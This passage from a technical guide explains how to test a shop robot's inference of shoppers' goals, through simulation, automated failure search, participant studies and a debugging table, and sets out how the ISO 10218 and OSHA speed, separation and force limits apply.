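A circular test is still a good way to find software errors, because a wrong model of people cannot be the cause of any failure. The assessor needs other tests to learn how the robot performs when its model is wrong.

Someone who hasn't seen the robot's model of people should program the simulated shoppers. These shoppers might walk straight until they are level with their shelf, turn back after passing it, or stop to read a message. The drop in performance from the circular test measures how much the robot depends on its assumptions about people.

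Fu and colleagues state the usual assumption of shared autonomy, that the person's true goal is among the robot's candidate goals. The assessor can break this assumption by deleting shelf B from the robot's list of candidates and then sending people to that shelf. The important result is how often the robot becomes confident enough in a wrong goal to act on it.

**A sudden change of goal.** *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses κ for the probability that the person doesn't change goals before the next update. Its effect depends on how often the robot updates. At ten updates a second, κ = 0.95 implies a change every two seconds on average, and κ = 0.995 implies one every 20 seconds. The simulated people should change goals more often than κ implies in some runs and less often in others. The assessor then measures how long the robot takes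 to recognise a real change and how often it reports one that didn't happen.

The assessor can train a simulated person to act as an adversary and cause collisions, as Hu and colleagues did. The failures show which movements the robot can't handle, but the failure rate doesn't predict how often accidents will happen.

Recordings of real people contain hesitations and detours that no designer thought of. However, a recorded person can't react to the robot and may walk straight through the place where it has stopped. A rule that makes recorded people step aside solves this, but it brings back an assumption about how people behave.

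### Searching for failures automatically

Designers tend to test the situations they can imagine. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues instead used software to search for situations in which a robot arm performed badly (*Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, 2023). In one task, a person steered the arm with a joystick while the arm inferred their target. In the other, a person and the arm worked on three objects in a shared workspace, and the arm tried to avoid the object the person was reaching for. The robot used the QMDP shortcut in both tasks.

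Bhatt and colleagues divided the possible situations into a grid, because a random search mostly finds easy situations and a search for the single worst one tends to return many versions of the same failure. For the joystick task, one axis was how far the person's commands strayed from the best path, and the other was the distance between the two possible targets. The software kept the situation with the longest completion time in each cell, which produced a map of where the robot had trouble.

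Filling the grid takes thousands of simulated runs, and each run of the shared task lasts a couple of minutes. The team therefore trained a neural network, called a surrogate, to predict the outcome without running the simulation. The search repeats these steps:

1. Use the surrogate to look for varied situations in which the robot should do badly.
2. Move any objects that are in impossible positions by the smallest distance that fixes the problem.
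3. Run the full simulation for the most promising situations and add the results to the grid.
4. Retrain the surrogate on these results, including the ones it predicted wrongly.

The team allowed each method 10,000 full simulations and scored the finished grids on how many cells they filled and how bad the situations were. It ran three comparisons, one on the joystick task and two on the shared task with different grids. Both versions of the surrogate search did significantly better than random search in all three, and better than MAP-Elites, an established search method, in two. On the joystick task, unlike MAP-Elites, they found failures in which the person steered almost perfectly and the targets were far apart. The surrogate also saved time on the shared task, but not on the joystick task, where a full simulation takes only a few seconds.

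In one failure on the shared task, the robot was slow to infer the person's goal. It planned to go to object 2 if the person wanted object 1 or 3, and to object 1 if the person wanted object 2. Suppose it gave objects 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 of being the person's goal. Object 2 would be the most likely goal, but the robot would still head there, because objects 1 and 3 would have a combined probability of 0.6. In the example the search found, the robot headed for object 2, then had to go all the way back to object 1.

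In another failure, the robot never gave a wrong goal a probability above 0.3. Its straight path brought the arm close to hitting itself or to a joint limit, so it had to stop and plan again. Someone who looked only at the total time might have blamed the delay on the robot's belief about the goal. The search also uncovered errors in the simulation, including places the real arm could reach but the simulated one couldn't.

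Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of the failures with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements. This shows that the failures can happen, but not how often. The team expects them to be rare, so a study of people behaving freely would need very many participants. The search also covers only behavior its simulated person can produce, and in the shared task that person followed a noisy-rational model. An extra experiment let the search also vary the person's speed and rationality, and this approach is better for anyone testing a shop robot.

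### Testing with participants

Jain and Argall (2019), in *Probabilistic Human Intent Recognition for Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, tested inference methods on people steering a robot arm. The participants were 24 people without motor impairments and six with a spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy. Half used a joystick, and the others used a sip-and-puff device, which responds to the user's breath and controls only one direction of movement at a time.

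The study compared four ways to infer which object the person wanted:

- the current distance from the hand to each object
- the whole path so far, compared with the best path to each object
- Bayesian updating based on distance
- Bayesian updating based on distance and the person's commands, using a noisy-rational model with β fitted to each person

To fit β, Jain and Argall had each person do a practice task and chose the value that gave the lowest log-loss for the goal. This criterion suits a robot that helps because it rewards recognising the goal instead of predicting each command.

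In the first stage, people steered without assistance while all four methods ran in the background, so every method received the same commands and none could influence them. For each task, people also did one trial in which they changed their goal, and a button press recorded the moment of the change. A method's answer counted as correct only when it gave the true goal a probability more than 30 percentage points above that of the next most likely goal.

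In the second stage, the robot began helping once the goal it rated most likely was 30 points ahead, and gradually took up to 70% of the control as the lead grew to 90 points. A method that recognises the goal sooner therefore gives more help, but a confident mistake pushes the arm towards the wrong object. Jain and Argall found that the choice of inference method and the limits of the control device both directly affected performance on the task.

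Only the two Bayesian methods provided assistance in the second stage, so the study is weaker evidence about how the older methods would affect completion times. The unassisted trials always came first, so practice may explain part of any improvement over them. An assessor can avoid this by varying the order of the conditions. The results for impaired users are also very uncertain because only three used each device.

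Trials in a shop should begin at low speed, with the close-range limit active and a staff member ready to stop the robot. Participants should come from outside the design team, and some should carry baskets, push trolleys or walk in pairs. They should rate their comfort and trust over several visits, because people may treat the robot differently as they get used to it.

### What the safety standards require

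ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the complete installation. The current edition of Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 edition doesn't use the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application, including the tool and the object the robot carries.

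The standard covers two main ways to protect someone near a moving robot. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away to avoid contact. Power and force limiting allows contact but limits how hard it can be. The annex on calculating the separation distance is binding, while the annex with contact limits is for information.

*Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes the first method as relying on external sensors that monitor the workspace. For the shop robot, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds would raise the stopping gap from 1.44 to 1.88 metres, because the person would move another 0.28 metres and the robot another 0.16 in that time. The protective distance also needs an allowance for sensor error.

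*Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, gives more detail on speed and force, although it is based on the 2011 and 2016 documents. When a worker programs a robot from inside its protected area, the robot may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second. In shared work that uses power and force limiting, the permitted speed instead depends on the moving mass and the part of the body the robot could hit.

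The force and pressure limits are meant to prevent pain. They are different for a brief impact, where the person can move away, and for contact that traps part of the body against something. The robot must not hit sensitive areas such as the face or throat. OSHA advises measuring the force and pressure of each expected contact before the installation is used, and checking periodically that the safety settings are still valid.

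The contents and introduction of the 2025 edition include no provision for relaxing these limits when a robot has inferred what a person intends to do. A builder should therefore not shorten the protective distance because the person will probably turn towards shelf A. That would make the inference part of a safety function, for which the standard has separate performance requirements. The robot can safely use its belief about the person's intention to slow down earlier or to choose between paths that already meet the limits. Anyone who wants to go further needs to justify it against the detailed requirements with a qualified safety assessor.

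The shop robot also falls outside the ISO (2025) standard, which excludes places open to the public and assumes that the people near the robot are working adults. Its methods are still a useful starting point, but a shop has children and untrained people in it, so the builder needs a separate risk assessment and the standards for robots in public places.

### Tracing a symptom to its cause

Logging the belief, the forecast, the chosen action and β makes it much easier to find out why a robot behaved badly. The table lists the most likely causes of five common problems and a first check for each.

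| Symptom | Likely causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | The robot guards against too many candidates, the forecast is too wide, or the model leaves out people's readiness to make room | Supply the true intention in simulation. If the robot still freezes, look at the planner and the model of people's reactions |
| Late braking | The belief is overconfident, the true intention is missing or below the threshold, or the software is too slow | Compare the belief just before braking with the calibration results, then measure the time from the person's step to the robot's response |
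| Swings between goals | The assumed chance of a change of mind is too high for the update rate, β is too high, or the tracking is noisy | Replay the encounter with a lower chance of change and see whether the swings stop |
| Constant low β | A goal is missing, the map is out of date, or the costs are wrong or in different units | Plot where the people with a low β end up. A cluster suggests a missing goal |
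| Too many questions | Candidates that need the same action are still separate, the threshold for keeping them is too low, or the predictions are poor | Count the questions whose answers changed the robot's action |
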